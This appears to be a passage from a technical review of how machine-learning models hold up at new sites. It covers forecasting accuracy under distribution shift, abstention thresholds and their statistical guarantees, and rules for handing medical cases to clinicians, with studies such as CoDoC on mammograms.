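This estimator had the least bias when Ulichney and Coston simulated outcomes for patients at three hospitals in eICU, an American intensive-care database. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated risk, and by more as testing depended more on age. The first estimator's advantage was less clear for total error, which includes random variation. A simpler estimator did about as well at two hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods. The simulation used the same rule for outcomes at every hospital, which guaranteed that the assumption about outcomes held.

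The choice of method made a practical difference on real laboratory results. For a blood marker of heart strain, the source error was significantly lower than the new estimate at two of the three hospitals, though nobody could check which was more accurate.

### Forecasts from a table of averages

Sometimes a hospital won't share patient records but will publish a table of its patients' characteristics. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, use such a table to forecast a model's AUC at the new site. They weight the source patients so that their average characteristics match those in the table. Many sets of weights usually do this, so they choose the most even one and calculate the AUC on the weighted patients.

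Their tables list averages separately for patients with and without the outcome, which can reveal changes that inputs alone would hide. In the aspirin example, half of all patients take aspirin at both hospitals, but among patients with the disease, 70% take it at the source and 50% at the target. A forecaster with these figures could see that aspirin is not a warning sign at the target. The method therefore still relies on labels, since someone at the target must already know the outcomes, but the forecaster doesn't need access to the patient records.

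In simulations, the true AUC fell from about 0.84 to 0.73, and the average forecast error was between 0.011 and 0.043. The error was largest when correlations between inputs differed strongly between settings, because such tables don't normally report correlations. El-Hay and Yanover also used British primary-care records to forecast how well stroke risk scores would work in other databases. For one score, ATRIA, the forecast's confidence interval included the true AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the forecast was closer to the true AUC than the British AUC was.

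*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) repeated the test on five American databases, predicting outcomes such as seizures in people treated for depression. Most forecasts for models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history were closer to the true AUC than the source AUC was, but some forecasts for models with only age and sex were further away. The software gave no estimate where the databases seemed to overlap too little. In one database, 97% of people were 65 or over, compared with 0.7% in another.

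*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of 84 studies, found that the AUC fell by 0.037 on average when researchers tested a model on outside data. A forecast error of 0.04 is slightly larger than that average fall. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.14, so the method would be most valuable if it could identify the large falls.

### Choosing a method without a diagram

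Someone with inputs from the target setting but no causal diagram can still use these methods, though each makes an assumption about what stayed the same.

| Method | What has to be true in the target |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model's average confidence equals its accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | The model is overconfident by the same amount as in the source |
| ATC | The share of low-confidence cases equals the error rate |
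| Disagreement between two models | The models disagree as often as one of them is wrong |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy changes along the same line as agreement |
| MOVAL | Confidence means the same as before within each predicted class |
| Ulichney and Coston's estimator | The outcome depends on the recorded inputs as before, and nothing unrecorded influenced both the outcome and who got the test |
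| Matching a table of averages | Whatever the table leaves out is the same as in the reweighted source data |

The confidence and agreement methods are most reliable when the change affects the mechanism that produces the inputs, such as a camera, and lowers the models' confidence. If the mechanism for the outcome changes, the inputs may look the same as before. A forecast of a large drop in accuracy is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a forecast of no drop is only weak evidence that the model is safe. El-Hay and colleagues suggest using their estimates to rule out poor models early, and expect that real external validation will still be necessary.

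A little causal knowledge or a few labels can greatly narrow the possibilities. A doctor at the flu clinic could test 20 feverish patients. About 18 would have flu if the disease had become more common, about 10 under covariate shift, and none if another virus were causing the fevers.

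## Can a system decline the cases it would get wrong?

A system can decline many of the cases it would get wrong if its confidence is lower on those cases than on the rest. This approach, called *selective prediction*, often uses the same confidence scores as estimates of accuracy for a whole setting, but applies them to one case at a time. If new cases resemble the ones used to set up the system, statistical methods can guarantee a limit on the error rate among the cases it answers. That guarantee no longer holds in a new setting, and in several tests from 2026 the error rate exceeded the limit.

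### The cost of an error and the cost of a refusal

The classic rule for when to decline is Chow's, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs ε, perhaps because a doctor then has to look at the case. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The total cost is a sum over cases, so the cheapest policy takes the cheaper option in each one:

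answer if 1 − p < ε,  decline if 1 − p > ε

If declining is a fifth as bad as making an error, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. For a yes-or-no question, it should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise decline. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, not its exact value.

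The penalty for declining can be hard to set, since a missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied two ways to avoid setting one. One fixes the highest acceptable error rate and answers as many cases as possible, and the other fixes the share of cases to answer and makes as few errors as possible. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which answers the cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off, though the cut-off may be in a different place. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a real model has only estimates.

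### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases a selective model answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. In this invented example, a hospital tries four thresholds on 400 held-out patients.

| Answer if confidence is at least | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk | Upper bound on the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 25% | 2 | 2% | 5.2% |
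| 90% | 200 | 50% | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 300 | 75% | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |
| 0% | 400 | 100% | 60 | 15% | 17.5% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions each mean little alone. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second. But the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

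### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Suppose the hospital wants at most 10% of the answers to be wrong. The 80% threshold seems good enough, with an observed selective risk of 9%, but another 400 patients might have given 12%. The last column of the table allows for this kind of luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same bound, which is the solution b of

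Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ

where n is the number of answered cases, k is the number of errors among them, and C(n, j) counts the ways to choose j cases from n. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ. The table uses δ = 10%.

Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. A common version of *Learn then Test* (2021), a general procedure for such guarantees, deals with this by testing the thresholds in a preset order, from strict to permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Here the 95% and 90% thresholds pass and the 80% threshold fails, so the hospital uses 90%. The procedure has at least a 90% chance of picking a threshold whose true selective risk is at most 10%.

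This guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. Random patients from one stable population meet this condition. If the first 400 patients come from one hospital and the rest from another with different patients, the orderings are not equally likely and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when it applies, it covers the average over all answered cases, not each patient or group.

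Conformal risk control is a related method that limits a loss on average instead of with high probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) amounts to choosing the least cautious setting whose average loss on n held-out cases is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the target. With a 10% target and 100 cases, that limit is 9.1%. The method requires that more caution never increases the loss on any case. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition the average loss can exceed the target by almost any amount.

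Selective risk doesn't fit the method directly, because a stricter threshold can remove right answers and so raise the share of wrong ones among those that remain. Counting wrong answers as a share of all cases solves that problem, since declining a case never adds an error. But a system that answers only 20% of cases and gets a quarter of those wrong would meet a 5% limit on this measure.

### Why the limit can fail in a new setting

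A change in the mix of cases can by itself push selective risk above the limit. Suppose that above the 90% threshold, the model errs on 3% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones. At the source hospital, 80% of its answers are on easy cases, so its selective risk is 6%. At a hospital where half of its answers are on hard cases, its selective risk is 10.5%.

A worse problem arises when high confidence no longer indicates the same accuracy as before. The aspirin model's confidence scores would be just as high at the second hospital, so it would decline to make predictions for the same kinds of patients there.

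Reweighting the held-out cases to match the target can fix the first problem but not the second. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control with this kind of reweighting and notes that large weights may require larger held-out samples. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of reweighting for guarantees that apply to each class separately. If the shift could be of any kind, unlabelled inputs aren't enough to certify the thresholds, so someone has to label cases from the target.

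### Language models in changing conditions

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on language models that choose from a list of options, as a company might use to sort customer messages. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They set the abstention thresholds to aim for a selective risk of 10%, using familiar tasks and, in some cases, two extra tasks that stood in for a shift.

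The test had nine shifted conditions. Some used a new subject, such as banking requests with 77 possible intents, posts about finance, or exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. In others, some answers became much more common, half of the requests matched none of the listed topics, or the researchers reordered or reworded the options. Each model went through every condition three times, for 27 runs in total.

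| Rule for declining | Small model: coverage | Small model: tests above 10% risk | Larger model: coverage | Larger model: tests above 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 43% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score | 38% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, strictest threshold everywhere | 33% | 3 of 27 | 53% | 2 of 27 |

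If the guarantee had held, roughly three tests or fewer should have exceeded the limit. The learned score did better than the top probability for the small model, perhaps because it also uses the number of options and the gap between the best two. The full system adds more signals and a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs, but switching thresholds made little difference. The rule in the last row did best, but Saeed and colleagues found it only when they analysed the results afterwards, so it still needs a fresh test.

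The models made some errors with such high confidence that no threshold could catch them. On the banking and finance tasks, 30% to 60% of the small model's decisions were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. The safe response was to decline almost every case, and the better rules did so. Another test removed the right option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The larger model, using the learned score, still answered 83% of the questions.

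With the limit set at 5% instead, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded it under shift, but only because it declined nearly every question. In five of six runs, it also declined every question on the familiar tasks.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

A better confidence signal would make selective prediction more useful, and one candidate is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this on five open models using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod used the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its answer as the confidence score, and compared it with the length-adjusted probability of the answer itself.

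For Qwen-7B, the self-check cut the AURC from 0.364 to 0.143 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.416 to 0.371 on TruthfulQA. The gain on ARC-Challenge was large partly because the answer's probability had barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones there (an AUC of 0.555). On TruthfulQA, that probability without the length adjustment was often the better choice, and it needs no second question.

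The self-check made some models' confidence a worse guide to whether their answers were right. On TruthfulQA, the AUC fell from 0.614 to 0.494 for a distilled DeepSeek model and from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama, which was therefore more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. This may be because a model can correct a reasoning error when it checks its answer, but will repeat a misconception it learned in training. Phalod does not claim that two question sets can establish this.

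Developers can also train a model to say when it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues found that one such method, TruthRL, beat withholding the original model's answers below a confidence threshold, mainly because the training also improved the model's answers. With a strong confidence score, the threshold was just as good at choosing what to withhold, and about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong with either method. When they trained models only for accuracy and then added a threshold, selective risk was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower on average than with three abstention-training methods at the same coverage. A threshold is also easy to tighten when a model moves to a riskier setting, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

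### A limit for every group

A change in the mix of cases can break an overall limit, so one remedy is to enforce the limit within each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, again with a 10% limit, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. When they moderately changed the mix of groups, a single threshold for all groups broke the limit in up to 47% of trials.

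The method arranges questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty, and sets a threshold for each group. It checks each question against the thresholds of the groups it belongs to, starting with the most specific, and the model answers if the question passes any of them. To make all the limits hold at once, the method divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups. With five groups and a 10% chance overall, each group gets 2%.

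On ARC-Challenge, two of the three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, one of these two models declined everything and the other still went slightly over the limit. The exact guarantee also requires separate data for each level of the tree, but the default version reuses the same data so that it needs fewer labels.

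This method protects against changes in the mix of groups named in advance. If the questions within a group become harder, its threshold may fail too. Finer groups would help, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, notes that a separate guarantee for each group becomes uninformative when the group has little data.

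### Increasing the shift step by step

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how the uncertainty estimates of 12 methods deteriorate as distribution shift grows, using seven engineering datasets. Each method predicts a quantity, such as the strength of a block of concrete, as a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers tuned every method on source data only, as an engineer would have to before deployment.

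When the test cases came from the same population as the training data, the ranges from conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the most severe shift, the average rates for the 11 methods that always give a range fell to between 40% and 75%. Careful tuning didn't help under that shift, since improvements on the source data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements on the target data.

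The twelfth method reweights the held-out data to match the target and abstains when too little of it is relevant. On five datasets, the severe shift took the inputs beyond anything in the source, as when a power plant runs on hotter days than any on record. The method sensibly abstained on 98% of those cases, but the answers it did give were not always reliable. Of the few ranges it gave for the strength of concrete samples, only 67% contained the true value.

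In the other two datasets, the inputs looked familiar but their relation to the outcome had changed. Engines developed a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated in warmer months stayed in use through the winter. The method can't detect such a change because it checks only whether the inputs are unusual.

### A robot monitor with no valid threshold

Sometimes the calibration procedure finds no threshold that meets the requested limits, which can serve as a warning before deployment. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The monitor reads the model's internal activity and raises an alarm when a failure score crosses a threshold.

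They used Learn then Test to limit two error rates of the alarm instead of selective risk. The alarm may go off in at most a chosen share of successful attempts, and it must go off before the failure in at least a chosen share of unsuccessful ones. They ran 14 experiments in simulation with different tasks or data splits. The procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of them, depending on the limits.

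When Learn then Test returned a threshold, both limits held for new attempts at familiar tasks in every experiment. A competing procedure always returned a threshold, but its false-alarm limit held on familiar tasks in only 57% to 71% of experiments. On unfamiliar tasks, that limit held in at most 21% of experiments for the competing procedure, compared with 40% to 86% for Learn then Test. These percentages are rough because there were so few experiments.

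A missing threshold is therefore a useful but limited warning. Without one, nobody can certify the requested performance even on familiar tasks, so it would be unwise to expect it on new ones. A valid threshold offers much less reassurance about new tasks, because the limits often failed there.

A threshold may also be missing only because there was too little data. At 90% confidence, certifying an error rate below 10% takes at least 22 answered cases with no errors. A limit of 5% takes at least 45, and 1% takes at least 230. SHIFT-JEV declined so much at a 5% limit partly because, with 60 to 350 answered cases for certification, the observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3%.

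The two alarm limits also give a lower bound on the alarm's positive predictive value:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of attempts that fail, β the guaranteed share of failures caught in time and α the limit on false alarms. With β = 60% and α = 20%, the bound is 75% if half of the attempts fail but 25% if a tenth do. In a new setting, π is the very number a forecaster is trying to predict.

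### What a fall in coverage reveals

Coverage is easy to monitor once cases arrive at a new site, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose the hospital's 90% threshold, which gave 50% coverage at the source, leads the model to answer for only 60 of the first 200 patients at a new clinic. The expected count is 100, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 14, so the clinic's patients almost certainly differ from the source's.

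Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use this idea to detect shifts in a system's inputs. They calculate the lowest plausible coverage at several thresholds if the input distribution has not changed, then check the coverage of each new batch against those bounds. On photographs with various artificial changes, the method generally detected shifts better than the existing methods they tested. They note that a similar check on selective risk would need labels.

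A fall in coverage shows that the model has low confidence more often, but not whether its remaining answers are reliable. If the clinic just gets more hard cases and the model declines them, selective risk may stay the same while the staff have more cases to handle. In the SHIFT-JEV tests, the larger model's coverage fell from about 89% on familiar tasks to 67% on MMLU, yet 16% of its remaining answers were wrong.

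Steady coverage doesn't prove safety either, as the aspirin example shows. When Saeed and colleagues changed only how common each answer was, alarms based on confidence detected the change in none of their simulated streams. Counting how often the model predicted each answer revealed it in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 cases. Accuracy hadn't fallen in those tests, so missing the change would have done little harm, but nobody could have known that from unchanged confidence scores alone.

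### Before the first case arrives

Confidence is calculated from an input, so without any inputs from the target, selective prediction can't forecast coverage or selective risk there. A forecaster who knows how the settings differ can fill the gap with the transport formula. If c(z) is the model's coverage for patients of type z, and r(z) its error rate when it answers them, then in the target

coverage* = Σ_z P*(z) c(z)

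selective risk* = Σ_z P*(z) c(z) r(z) / coverage*

Suppose the model answers for 90% of patients under 65 and gets 4% of those answers wrong, while for older patients it answers for 50% and gets 10% wrong. At a source hospital where 20% of patients are older, its coverage is 82% and its selective risk is 4.7%. At a hospital where 70% are older, we would forecast 62% coverage and a selective risk of 7.4%. As with the earlier forecasts of error rates, we are assuming that the model has the same coverage and error rate within each age group at both hospitals.

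## Can a system learn when to hand a case to a person?

A system can learn to hand over the cases on which a person is more likely to be right, which is called *learning to defer*. In tests on stored medical images, combining a model with clinicians was often more accurate than using either alone. Selective prediction depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong, while learning to defer also depends on how well the person would do on the same case. The deferral rule can therefore fail in a new setting if either the patients or the staff are different.

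### Comparing two chances of being right

Suppose a hospital's model answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Here is how that threshold and a deferral rule would treat three invented cases.

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | 80% threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scan | 95% | 90% | Model answers | Model answers |
| Blurred scan | 60% | 55% | Doctor answers | Model answers |
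| Rare condition that doctors know well | 85% | 98% | Model answers | Doctor answers |

The threshold sends the doctor a scan that the model reads better than the doctor does, and leaves the model one that the doctor would almost certainly get right.

To derive the deferral rule, let h(x) be the model's answer for inputs x, M the expert's answer and Y the truth. Let r(x) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The error rate of the whole team is

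L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(X)) · 1{h(X) ≠ Y} + r(X) · 1{M ≠ Y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For a case with inputs x, giving the answer k leads to an error with probability 1 − P(Y = k | x), and handing the case over leads to one with probability 1 − P(M = Y | x). Each case adds to the total separately, so the best policy takes the smaller of these in every case:

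hand over if P(M = Y | x) > max_k P(Y = k | x)

With several experts, the system compares its own best answer with that of the best expert for the case. Chow's rule for declining is the special case in which the expert has the same error rate on every case. The expert may know things that aren't in x, for instance from talking to the patient, and so can beat even the best possible model.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of the problem to David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020.

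### Training with a substitute loss

Developers can't train a neural network directly on the team's error rate. Training makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce the loss, but a small change usually leaves every answer and handover the same. The error rate then doesn't move, so it provides no information about which changes would reduce it. Developers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute that responds to small changes.

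Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. The network gives each answer k a share q_k and handing over a share q_defer, with all the shares adding up to 1. The loss for one training case is

−log q_Y − 1{M = Y} · log q_defer

The first term rewards a high share for the true answer. The second rewards a high share for handing over, but only if the expert got this case right. If a is the expert's chance of being right, the average loss is lowest when

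q_k = P(Y = k | x) / (1 + a),  q_defer = a / (1 + a)

Suppose the two possible answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The best shares are then 37% for the first answer, 16% for the second and 47% for handing the case over. Handing over has the largest share, as the deferral rule requires.

A substitute is *consistent* if driving it to its lowest possible value also drives the true error rate to its lowest possible value. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first consistent substitute for this problem. The guarantee says little about a network that stops short of the minimum. For a newer substitute with one expert, Montreuil and colleagues' bound becomes

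excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess substitute loss)

if both parts of the loss have equal weight. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that the team's error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best possible. To guarantee 1 point, the excess loss has to be below 0.00005.

Consistent methods can also do badly in practice. Montreuil and colleagues gave an image classifier simulated experts with largely overlapping knowledge. An extension of Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 81.5% accuracy with 8 experts and 71.2% with 32, while the same network without any experts reached about 91%. The extended method's substitute adds a term for every expert who is right, so a large group of experts distorts the training. The newer substitute estimates each expert's chance of being right separately, and its accuracy stayed at about 92%.

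### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), built mainly by researchers at Google, is the best-known clinical system of this kind. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, after a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model, so CoDoC works as an add-on that uses only the model's confidence score.

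To set up CoDoC, a hospital needs past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinician does better at each score, given how the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms. It smooths the estimates because many different cut-offs fit equally well when the data include only a few cancers.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

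| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set to avoid false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set to find cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

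The last row is the strongest result. CoDoC matched ordinary double reading on cancers found, raised fewer false alarms and needed a third of the reading. (The abstract says 25% fewer false alarms, but the figures in the table imply about 20%.)

The result for a single reader is less convincing. The version that needs only 0.15 reads per woman raised fewer false alarms than double reading, but it found 64.4% of the cancers instead of 67.6%, a difference of about 13 women. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than double reading. In their statistical test, they counted a loss of up to 5 percentage points as "non-inferior".

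CoDoC can also show that deferral isn't worthwhile. In a test on 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, it reduced false alarms for three of five commercial models. The other two were much better than the radiologists, and even a very flexible rule fitted to the test answers hardly improved on either model alone, so no rule based on the model's score could have helped much. A hospital with a few hundred labelled cases could run a rough version of this check before paying for a deferral system.

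*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later built on the idea with a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. The system's results held up fairly well on two outside test sets. But CoDoC's own evidence comes from old records, and Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are still necessary.

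### When the cases change

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on American mammograms from a population that the diagnostic model hadn't been trained on. The model did clearly worse there than in Britain. With CoDoC, 50% of cancers were found, the same as for a single radiologist, while the share of healthy women cleared rose from 88.0% to 91.2%.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had set up CoDoC again with 8,783 labelled cases from the new population. The test therefore shows that a hospital can adapt the rule, but not that a rule from elsewhere will work without being adapted. They report that 40 local cases were enough for an improvement, which is hard to interpret because 40 randomly chosen women would usually include one cancer or none.

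Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) report a less favourable result in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*. They trained two learned-deferral methods to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in a collection of 101,442 photographs of the retina, and compared them with five ways of measuring a model's uncertainty and handing over the most uncertain cases.

Even on familiar photographs, as the learned methods handed over more images, their accuracy on the rest rose at first but began to fall at about 15% handed over for one method and 40% for the other. One of them had learned to hand over mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it could classify them. When the researchers added visual noise, this method kept handing over images it would have classified correctly. Most of the uncertainty methods did better on familiar images, and two of the five still behaved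 as intended with noise.

The study covers one dataset and two learned methods. It does not test the main advantage of learned deferral, because neither training loss included an expert's actual answers and the researchers scored only the images the model kept. Every model classified photographs from a new type of camera so poorly that Wundram and Baumgartner saw no point in testing deferral on them.

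### When the expert changes

Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, while the source hospital's radiologist errs on 10% of both. The best rule is to hand every older patient's case to the radiologist. The table shows what happens if a new hospital copies that rule.

| Hospital | Older patients | Radiologist's error rate on older patients | Team's error rate | Model's error rate alone |
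|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| New, with an equally good radiologist | 50% | 10% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| New, with a less experienced radiologist | 50% | 25% | 15% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the hospital does worse with the handover rule than with the model alone. It could not detect this from the patients' scans. In a selection diagram, the radiologist's answer is a variable with its own mechanism, and a forecaster who suspects that radiologists differ should draw a selection node pointing to it.

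Much of the theory doesn't account for changes in the cases or the experts. Montreuil and colleagues acknowledge that they compare rules "under a fixed deployment distribution" and that changes in expert behaviour would need a further model. Some evidence suggests that ordinary differences between experts are manageable. CoDoC improved the results of every British reader whose opinions hadn't been used to set it up, although those readers all worked in the same screening programme.

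An expert can also change during a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. To allow for such changes, they proposed a rule that replaces the expert's fixed chance of being right with one that depends on the time t:

hand over if P_t(M_t = Y | x) ≥ max_k P(Y = k | x)

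A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. It also receives the expert's results on earlier cases, but only those the system handed over, since nobody asked the expert about the rest. This method was compared with an ordinary deferral rule on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Simulated expert | Ordinary rule | Rule that follows the expert |
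|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, accuracy | Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| | Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| | Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | Radiologist, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| | Radiologist, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Abusive posts, accuracy | Declines steadily | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| | Warms up, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| | Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

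The new rule did better every time. Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern rather than from following the recent record. On the photographs, withholding the expert's results lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. The record helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added no more than about 0.6 points.

This is a drawback at a new hospital. The system learned each pattern from an expert whose accuracy it could observe throughout training, but the new staff may tire at other times or for other reasons. The system could detect this only from their recent record, which contributed little in these tests. A system that rarely hands over cases also can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

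The experts in the table were simulated. For the photographs, Mou and colleagues also replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, and the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the smallest could be due to chance. For the X-rays, they took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists and exaggerated it so that differences between the methods would be visible.

### Experts who come and go

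Experts also go off shift, and new ones arrive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this situation that learns while in use. For each case, the algorithm is given the list of available experts and either answers or picks one of them. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right.

The algorithm's *regret* is its total loss beyond that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T cases, the expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guaranteed limit on average regret per case therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. If one option is almost always clearly the best, total expected regret grows no faster than √T, and halving the limit takes four times as many cases. Both proofs assume, among other things, that a single linear rule of the kind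 the algorithm uses can reach the lowest possible substitute loss on every case.

Dang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert started by knowing two categories and guessing on the others, then gradually switched to knowing the other two. The experts' availability also varied. The penalty for consulting an expert was a tenth of the penalty for an error. The algorithm mostly chose experts who classified the story correctly, and its overall accuracy rose even as the experts' knowledge shifted.

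An algorithm like this adapts to a new setting by making mistakes there, so it can't forecast them. It also has to try options at random to find out how good they are. Under the schedule in the main proof, it would still choose at random 10% of the time after 1,000 cases, and some of those choices would be random answers. Random answers are harmless when sorting news but unacceptable when diagnosing patients, so a hospital would have to limit the random choices to which qualified person gets a case.

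### More cases than the staff can read

A good deferral rule can still send people more cases than they have time to read. In the radiologist example, the source hospital hands over 40 of every 200 patients, and the new hospital would hand over 100. Suppose the new hospital's radiologist is as good as the one at the source but has time for only 60. If the model handles the remaining 40 deferred cases, the team's error rate is 9.5% instead of the expected 7.5%.

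With limited staff, the cases to hand over first are those where the person has the largest advantage:

hand over if P(M = Y | x) − max_k P(Y = k | x) > c

The hospital raises c until its staff can manage the number of cases handed to them. This is equivalent to adding a penalty for each consultation. In one of Montreuil and colleagues' experiments, raising the penalties increased the share of cases that the model kept from 77% to 94%. A value of c that suits one hospital may produce too many handovers at another, so each hospital has to set its own.

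Reported workloads vary widely. CoDoC needed 0.15 or 0.34 reads per case with one British reader, depending on its settings, and roughly half a read per case in the two American tests. The models, populations and settings differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of moving to a new site. Still, a hospital that based its staffing on the lowest British figure could need about three times as many readers as it planned for. The liver system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

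Before using a system, a hospital that has unlabelled scans can estimate its workload by running the model on them and counting the handovers. Without scans, it can combine the handover rate for each kind of patient with its own patient mix, as in forecasts of coverage for selective prediction.

### How people do on the cases they are sent

None of these studies measured how clinicians perform on cases that a system has handed to them. CoDoC's results rely on opinions that readers gave while working through all the mammograms in the usual way. A reader who received only a third of them, mostly difficult ones, might take more care or tire sooner. The reader would also know that each case was hard for the system, which could change how often the reader suspects cancer.

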